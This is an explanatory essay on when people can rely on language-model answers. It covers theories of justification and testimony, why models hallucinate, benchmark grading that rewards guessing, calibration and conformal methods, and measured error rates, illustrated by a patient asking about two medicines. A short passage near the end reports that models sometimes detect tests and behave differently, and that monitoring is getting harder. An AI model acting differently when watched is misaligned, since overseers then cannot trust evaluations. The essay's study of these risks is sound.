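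It is hard to disagree, but the example doesn't show that error rates are unimportant. The test with random labels shows that the real labels matched something in the photographs, but not what. If the two groups of pictures had come from different places, the program might have learned to recognise the place. The 95% figure also applies to a collection in which about 39% of people were in the "criminal" group. Suppose the program is right about 95% of each group, and the police use it in a town where 1% of people belong in that group. Of 10,000 residents, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so 84% of those it flagged would be innocent. Anyone with the right reference class would distrust the program without a theory of justification. Durán's other indicators are valuable because they help people notice when they have the wrong reference class.

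Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the same approach to people who work with AI. Complementarity means that a person and a program together make fewer errors than either would alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat a history of complementarity as one indicator of reliability, with several limits. Nobody can measure it at the moment of decision, because that would require knowing the right answer. It may not last when the developer updates the program, and a good average can hide bad results for some groups of patients. It is also relative, so a pair can achieve it and still make many errors. For example, if a doctor is wrong in 40% of cases and a program in 45%, the two together achieve complementarity even if they are wrong in 35%.

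"True most of the time" is similarly too weak for the patient, who may need a source that is wrong less than 0.5% of the time. Computational reliabilism can explain why she doesn't need to see inside the model, but before she acts she needs an error rate as well as indicators of reliability. The indicators can help her judge whether a published error rate still applies, for example by showing whether anyone repeated the test after the last update. Marchal and colleagues also accept that a system can give justified outputs without understanding them if it reliably tracks the truth, but they want such systems to be open to being proved wrong and to have technical means of tracing where information came from. Both would help people find out when a source had stopped being reliable.

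### Reliable answers that nobody understands

Hila agrees that language models can be reliable, but denies that reliability is enough for knowledge. In Hila's view, models pass on information whose basis other people have already worked out, but lack reflective justification for it, meaning that they don't understand why it is true. A person who accepts a model's answer without understanding it also lacks that justification.

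Hila's proposed requirements are less strict than this suggests. Hila holds that people should understand the basis on which a claim counts as true or, where they don't, consistently assess how reliable the source is. This duty applies in the areas where they are competent. A pharmacist should therefore know why two medicines interact, while the patient may rely on a source that she has good grounds to trust. Hila's proposal is close to the error-rate requirement, but it applies to belief as well as action.

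The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a counterexample to the claim that models only pass on what people have already justified, because no human had worked out the proof in advance. A defender of Hila could reply that the result becomes knowledge in the full sense only when people have studied the proof. Root.cz reported that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, were organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT.

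Hila mainly worries that if models are usually right, people have less reason to understand things for themselves, and a society in which everyone relies on models will produce less understanding. If every pharmacist in a city looks up drug interactions with the same model and stops learning how the liver breaks down drugs, their customers may get better answers than before. But when the model is wrong about a new drug, nobody will be left who finds the answer odd or who could write the leaflet that a future model needs.

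The patient doesn't take this harm into account, because one more person relying on the model makes almost no difference. The same is true of the danger of many people relying on one shared answer. Hila proposes norms for individual users, rules within institutions and, in some cases, legal limits. How far these measures need to go depends on what people do with the time they save. A pharmacist who no longer memorises tables of drug interactions could spend the time learning how interactions work, or could serve more customers.

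### Whether a model's answer is testimony

People learn most of what they know from others, and they usually can't check it. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that a model's text can't take the place of a person's word, even if the two texts are identical. A person who makes a claim stakes some of her reputation on it. Others keep track of how often she is right on different subjects, and they can ask what she meant, what she is unsure of and how she found out. TsviBT holds that a model's text has no such person behind it.

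Questioning people helps to uncover shared sources. In TsviBT's example, David thinks his group should shun Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. By asking them, David can find out whether they both got this from Eve, in which case he has one accusation against Alice rather than two. In a model's answer, a claim that one person made and others repeated may look like common knowledge. TsviBT calls this a kind of pollution, because unsourced claims then pass for a consensus.

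Commenters on the essay replied that people often fail the same test. Academics with secure jobs have published fraudulent work without serious consequences, and friends repeat things they haven't checked. One commenter suggested that the essay should just tell people to check dubious sources, human or not, before citing them, and added that a model is easier to question than a book or a dead author. Others said that most factual text should be judged by whether it matches the world. If a model forecasts some subject better than experts do, they would want to read its forecasts.

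These replies are convincing about belief, because a good record can justify relying on a source whether or not it has a reputation to lose. They are less convincing about questioning, because a model answers follow-up questions with further predictions from the same parameters, whereas a person who saw an accident can report details she left out the first time. TsviBT accepts that much human speech isn't testimony in this sense either, and regards that as a problem too.

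The essay's advice is most useful to someone who passes on a model's answer. TsviBT says a model's text isn't the testimony of the person who shares it, whatever one thinks about machines. So the patient should tell her husband that the answer came from a model and that she hasn't checked it.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, looks for a middle position. Most theories of testimony exclude machines because they assume that a speaker must have intentions, must be open to blame and must be someone whom others can trust and who can betray them. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls a recorded announcement at a railway station "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers can rely on it. Freiman agrees that machines lack these human features, but thinks that philosophers need a way to describe what people learn from them.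 On Freiman's definition, a person gets knowledge by AI-testimony if

- an AI's output states a claim, or she can infer the claim from it
- an AI generated the output, and it reached her with no other human directly involved
- receiving it feels much like hearing the same thing from a person
- the claim is true

Responsibility falls on the people and institutions behind the system. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands", because so many people contribute that it is hard to say who should answer for a mistake. The company that built the patient's model might lose customers if its drug advice were often wrong. But nobody there considered her question, so nobody is vouching for this particular answer.

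A separate category is sensible, but the definition is too generous because it doesn't require the source to be reliable. If a model is wrong about rare drugs 40% of the time and the patient happens to get a right answer, she meets all four conditions and so has knowledge by this definition, although she was lucky. The condition about how it feels is also odd, since the same answer would be just as trustworthy in a table of figures as in a friendly voice. If anything, a human manner makes it easier for people to forget that they don't know how often the source is wrong.

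### Which corrections survive training

Reynolds asks how a mistake in a language model's answer could come to light, setting aside the question in much of the philosophical debate of whether the model's words refer to anything in the world. If a laboratory instrument reports that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, staff can test the instrument against known samples, look at its log and repeat the measurement. If a model without tools writes the same sentence because such numbers are typical of such reports, none of these checks affects what it writes. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be equally true, but only the laboratory can find out if it is wrong.

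A model can benefit from corrections that people made before its training. Over decades, for example, patients reported side effects, regulators changed their warnings and publishers revised their leaflets. This made the text more accurate, and a model trained on it may be more accurate too. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability and contrasts it with live answerability, where a new discrepancy can still change the output.

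An old correction improves a model's answer only if it is included in the training text and the model learns it. Thousands of people have had reason to correct what is written about a common painkiller, but far fewer have done so for a rare antihistamine, so the patient has more reason to be careful with an answer about the antihistamine. The patient also has reason to be careful when a correction is recent, because pages with the old claim may outnumber those with the new one. If 1,000 pages say the combination is safe and 50 carry the new warning, a model that has learned what usually comes next may well repeat the old claim.

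Reynolds predicts that each remedy will help with only some kinds of mistake. Asking a model several times should help when its mistakes are inconsistent. Search should help when the answer is on record, and running a program should help when a failed test can reveal the fault. Training on people's preferences should make answers more pleasant to read before it makes them more accurate. If every remedy improved every kind of task about equally, that would count against the theory.

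Reynolds says that a system has corrective control only if live and sufficiently independent checks let it detect and repair new mistakes. If a regulator issued a warning about the patient's two medicines last week, she could ask a model without search repeatedly and never learn of it. A model with search could find the warning, but it could also find a page that another model wrote last year from the old leaflets, which would look like confirmation but only repeat the mistake.

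## How often language models are wrong and how well their confidence shows it

A language model that has learned nothing reliable about two medicines often gives a definite answer instead of replying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

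Kalai and colleagues trace language models' errors to two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, and then developers adjust it to give better answers.

### Facts without a pattern

A model can learn spelling well in the first stage of training because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it must learn each one separately. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will make mistakes about such facts even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them.

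1. Mix true statements with an equal number of false ones chosen at random.
2. Use the model to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability.
3. If the model sorts many of them wrongly, and its probabilities are calibrated overall, then it must be giving a good deal of probability to false statements.
4. A model writes statements about as often as their probabilities imply, so it will write false ones.

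When a question has many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday, the share of a model's written statements that are false is at least about twice the share of statements it wrongly judges to be true or false. The factor of two doesn't apply when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether two medicines are safe together, but a model that can't tell the right answer from the wrong one will still make mistakes.

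For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a model's minimum error rate depends on what share of them appear only once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 are of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird is of a species she has never logged is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many drug interactions are easier to predict than birthdays because they follow from how the body breaks the drugs down. A model might therefore be right about a pair of medicines that its training text never mentions together, but it has less information to use when the drugs are rare.

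Kalai and Santosh Vempala had argued earlier, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), that a model which predicts text well will produce some false statements. Hallucinations are still avoidable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. The second stage of training could in principle move a model closer to this behaviour.

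### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues think the second stage often fails to do this because developers want high scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a probability q of being right, it adds q points on average, while declining adds none. To get the highest average score, a model should therefore guess whenever q is above zero.

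Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and their best guess on each of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. One model declines to answer those 30, and the other guesses.

| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 24 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 70 | 76 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | 70 | 52 |
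| Score with 9 points off per error | 70 | −140 |

On an ordinary benchmark the second model wins, although it has given 24 false answers and the first has given none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess with probability q of being right then adds q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so this is the same as the patient's rule for acting with B = 1 and H = 9. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

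"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers, because a single model could then do best at every threshold. A secret penalty for wrong answers would favor cautious models if it were high and bold ones if it were low. The paper also recommends changing existing benchmarks instead of adding new ones, since developers would still be competing on the old ones. Of ten widely used benchmarks it reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale but may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented details. In four of the ten, a language model does some of the grading, so a wrong answer that sounds right may earn a point.

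Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than not answering when the search finds nothing useful. Human ratings can strengthen that incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that if training rewards confident, detailed answers more than accurate ones, models will learn to invent details.

The argument shows that guessing raises scores on most benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how many false answers this causes. *Honesty over Accuracy* provides better evidence that grading makes a difference, because models in it learned to decline after training with a penalty. A company can also choose not to train for the standard score and accept a lower ranking for a model that declines more often.

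### Whether a false answer is a guess

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, the American blogger Scott Alexander objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes models sound mad. He compares their false answers to guesses in a school exam. A student who has never heard of the cotton gin will tick a box at random, but would be too embarrassed to write an essay about it with made-up sources. Embarrassment doesn't restrain a model, and in training even a wild guess is occasionally right. Alexander therefore thinks the interesting question is why models sometimes don't make things up. He answers that companies reduce the habit in later training to a level they consider acceptable.

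Alexander first planned to call the false answers lies. He reports that researchers who look inside a model while it is making something up find active features related to deception. Friends talked him out of the word "lies" because the model has no better answer to hide.

"Guess" describes the three birthdays well. If guesses leave traces inside a model, as Alexander says, developers may be able to detect them and warn the user. But some false answers have other causes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. The likely cause is that models process text in chunks of several letters, since a related model that spelled the word out first correctly answered 1. Models also repeat false or outdated statements from their training text, and developers looking for signs of guessing would find nothing unusual in those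 answers.

### Ways to estimate the chance of error

Developers can read the probability that a model gives each possible next token. If "yes" gets 0.93, they might take that as the chance that the combination is safe. This assumes that the probability of the wording matches the probability that the claim is true. The assumption is most reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In ordinary text, the same claim can be worded in many ways. If "Yes" gets 0.5 and "It's generally safe" gets 0.4, neither figure is the probability of the claim that both answers make.

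Kalai and colleagues explain why the first stage of training tends to keep these probabilities roughly calibrated. If a model gave its favoured statements too much probability on average, lowering all those probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training would already have lowered them. Later training can undo this calibration. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before training with rewards and worse calibration after it.

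The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. This assumes that the model has learned to match the figures it gives to its accuracy on that kind of question. It may have learned to imitate the confidence people express without learning how often its own answers are right.

**Agreement across repeated samples.** Asking a model the same question several times can reveal wrong answers if they vary while right answers recur. This would have exposed the birthday guesses, because three dates picked at random from 365 all match only about once in 133,000 attempts. It works much less well for yes-or-no questions, where three random guesses all agree a quarter of the time. It also fails if the model repeats the same mistake, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it counted the Ds.

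In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, recommends comparing several models and asking any model that disagrees with the others to explain why. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is only limited reassurance because different models often make the same mistakes.

A separate checker can read a question and a language model's answer and estimate whether the answer is right. The checker may be another language model, or a small program trained to detect signs of error in the first model's internal activity. Research from 2022 found that this activity helps predict whether an answer is accurate. The checker's estimates depend on the new question resembling the examples it was trained on. If the checker and the first model learned from the same outdated sources, the checker is also unlikely to catch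 the resulting mistakes.

Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, argues that as models do longer and more complex tasks, they make more separate claims than anyone can check by hand. That is a good reason to build automatic checkers, but someone still has to measure how often the checkers are wrong.

Conformal methods delete doubtful claims from an answer until the rest meets a target error rate. For example, a hospital might want no more than 5% of its answers to contain a false claim.

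1. Staff collect 99 answers and mark every claim in them as true or false.
2. One of the methods above gives each claim a score.
3. For each answer, staff note the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Deleting every claim with that score or less would remove all the false ones. If the answer has no false claims, they note zero.
4. They put the 99 numbers in order, from lowest to highest, and take the 95th as the cut-off.
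5. From each new answer, software deletes every claim that scores no higher than the cut-off.

If staff had marked the new answer too, its number would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. So the chance is at least 95% that its number is no higher than the cut-off, in which case all the false claims are removed from the answer.

The method works even if the scores are poor, although poor scores mean deleting many true claims as well. It assumes that new questions come from the same source as the marked ones. The 5% is an average, so the hospital could meet it and still be wrong much more often about rare drugs. A target of 0.5% would need at least 199 marked answers. If the answer is a single claim, such as "Yes, that's safe", deleting it amounts to declining to answer.

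### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for an answer and a confidence figure. The table gives the model's results on three sets of 200 questions.

| Kind of question | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Science | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| School maths, with no explanation to work from | 92.4% | 24.0% |

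The model was slightly underconfident about trivia and far too confident about maths, but its average confidence was nearly the same for both. Someone who saw only the 92% figure couldn't have told whether it came from trivia or maths. When the researchers supplied a correct explanation with each maths problem, accuracy rose to 97% and confidence to 99%. When they supplied a misleading one, accuracy fell to 16.5%, but confidence was still 88%. So if the patient pastes a misleading web page into her question, she may get a wrong answer with little sign of doubt.

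Newer models are far more accurate, but they can still be badly overconfident about hard questions. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists May 2026 results for a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. Calibration error here means the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points |
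| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points |

If Gemini had stated the same confidence every time, a gap of 51 points would mean it was about 97% confident and right less than half the time. GPT-5.4 Pro got almost as many questions right with a much smaller gap, so models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Much weaker models in the same table had gaps of nearly 80 points.

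These figures exaggerate the problem for everyday questions. As Dorst's example of Georgie showed, a set of unusually hard questions can make a source look more overconfident than it generally is. The companies have also released newer models since May. But the patient can't easily tell whether a question about a rare medicine is hard, and the results suggest that a model's confidence may not fall much on hard questions.

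### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can train models to state better figures. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, trained three small open models to end each solution with an assessment of their own reasoning and a confidence score from 0 to 10. Part of the reward was

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% earns 0.60 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.76, which is the most that any figure can earn.

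On its own, this reward has a loophole. A model could write an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and collect the full amount. Sun and colleagues also gave one point for a right answer, which closes the loophole. An answer with a probability q of being right then earns, with honest confidence,

q + 1 − q(1 − q) = 1 + q²

This grows with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is. Two further rewards encouraged a clear layout. Sun and colleagues also mostly chose problems that a similar model had got wrong, so that the models wouldn't learn to state high confidence every time.

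They compared the results with those of matching models rewarded only for right answers. On four sets of maths and science questions, reliability improved by 42.4% on the researchers' own measure, while accuracy stayed about the same. So better confidence figures needn't make a model less accurate. But the method needs an automatic way to mark each answer, which is easy for maths problems and much harder for most medical advice. Calibration that a model learns on maths may also not carry over to questions about medicines.

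### Error rates in late 2026

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on 544 questions that most people find easy. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

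The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and its consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of such a drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The single-try rate is the right figure for someone who asks one question once, but a company that runs the same task thousands of times needs to know how often the model can do it without a failure. Each of the five best models answered at least one variant correctly in every group, so inconsistency explains their mistakes better than a complete lack of ability does.

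The easy questions that produced an error rate of 2% to 4% came in groups, each starting from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. A random sample of easy questions would presumably produce fewer errors. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing things in pictures, which has little to do with a typed question about medicines.

Questions about voting are closer to the patient's, because people act on the answers and a mistake can harm them. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a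 required step. Across all the election questions, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

Error rates varied widely around this average. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven chatbots answered equally many of these questions, the other four were wrong only about 7% of the time on average. A Claude user who knew only the overall 13.9% would have underestimated its error rate by more than half. The researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question.

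The companies questioned whether the figures describe what their users see. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that a separate comparison with the ordinary website had given similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections. If so, the October figure for Copilot was already out of date when NPR reported it.

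### When a measured rate stops applying

An update can change a model's error rate within weeks. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and replaced it on 29 October with a version that gives shorter and less flattering answers. In OpenAI's own tests, the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six measures, though fewer than the model offered in August. On HealthBench, the company's set of health questions, the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the hardest questions from 27.2 to 22.8.

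The patient would probably have noticed only that the answers were shorter. If she had tested the model in mid-October, her results would have applied to a version she could no longer use in November. She might still assume the new version was similar, but she would have to allow that it might be worse.

The software around a model can matter as much as the version. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software connecting it to the puzzles, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Similarly, a test of drug questions that lets the model search the web doesn't measure the error rate of the patient's model, which answers without searching.

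In early 2024, researchers found that five models gave inaccurate answers about elections more than half the time. Meta objected that they had tested Llama 2, which it offers to developers, rather than the assistant the public uses. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta put the same questions to its public assistant, which mostly referred people to state election authorities. The objection was fair, but an error rate for the public assistant would have made it more useful.

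An error rate measured on one kind of question may also not hold for another, as GPT-4o's results on trivia and maths show. Translating the questions can change the rate too. On the same multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o was right 81% of the time in English and 76% in Mandarin.

A test of behaviour can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and acts differently. Anthropic has found that its models sometimes do this, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Monitoring a model in use might reveal the difference, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

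### How people respond to confident wording

The translated questions come from Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They had GPT-4o and two smaller models answer 7,494 questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted the models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely". Native or advanced speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded. About 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong across the five languages, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

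Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weak expressions in it. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

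| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated share both wrong and relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the first two. Most of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese contained weak expressions such as "I think", but the same bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging gave them less protection. A company that tested its warnings only on English speakers would have missed this difference.

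Showing people only the opening of a reply was a good way to isolate the effect of the wording, because they couldn't judge the answer itself. In real life they sometimes can, and might reject a strongly worded answer that looks wrong. Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate doesn't account for this, and it also combines rates measured on different sets of questions.

Rathi and colleagues call the results overreliance, but whether people relied too much depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Participants in the experiment weren't deciding whether to swallow something. If 11% of strongly worded answers in English are wrong, relying on them is reasonable for anyone whose limit on the error rate is above 11%, as it might well be for a geography quiz. By that standard, the people who looked up a third of the answers were being cautious. For someone with a limit of 5%, relying on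 any of these answers without checking would be a mistake.

People relied even more on plain replies, such as "The answer is…", than on strongly worded ones. The researchers note that models rarely express uncertainty unless prompted. The patient's bare "yes" is therefore the kind of reply that people rely on most, although it doesn't show how confident the model is. Other studies they review found that people rely more on a model when it seems human and when it gives explanations. One found that people had more trust in answers that expressed moderate uncertainty, so admitting some doubt needn't reduce trust.

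Strongly worded answers were a little more likely to be right. In English, GPT-4o was wrong in about 19% of all its answers and 11% of its strongly worded ones. In earlier English-language research, from 2023, models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. One explanation was that people on online forums, which supply much of the training text, often ask questions confidently and hedge their answers.

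### The patient's two medicines

None of these tests measured how often a model is wrong about drug combinations, so the patient can only use error rates from other questions. The table shows what some of these rates would imply if B = 1, H = 19 and phoning the pharmacist counts as a loss of 0.05.

| Borrowed error rate | Where it comes from | Take the pill unchecked | Phone first |
|---|---|---|---|
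| 3% | The best models on easy questions | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 5.1% | Clear errors on all election questions | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| 10% | ChatGPT on how to vote | −1.00 | 0.85 |
| 33% | Claude on how to vote | −5.67 | 0.62 |

If she can't phone, whether she should take the pill depends on which rate she uses, and she has no good reason to prefer the 3% rate, which is low enough for her to take it. If a mistake could put her in hospital and her limit is 0.5%, all four rates are far too high. If she can phone, she should do so whichever rate is most accurate.

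She could ask the model how sure it is. If it replies "95%", that means a 5% chance of error when taken at face value, which is right at her limit. But she doesn't know how often the model is right about medicines when it states 95%, and in the tests above, models stated high confidence on questions they mostly got wrong. A reply of "60%", or a different answer when she asks again, would be more useful because it would give her a reason to leave the pill in its box. A high figure or a repeated "yes" isn't enough for her to skip the call.

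A pharmacy could measure the error rate it needs. It would have to use the same version of the model as its customers, with search switched off if theirs is off, and ask about pairs of medicines like the ones they take. To show that the error rate is below 0.5%, it would need about 600 relevant answers without a mistake, which would take 20 days at 30 answers a day. The version of GPT-6 Luna that reached free users on 7 October lasted 22 days.
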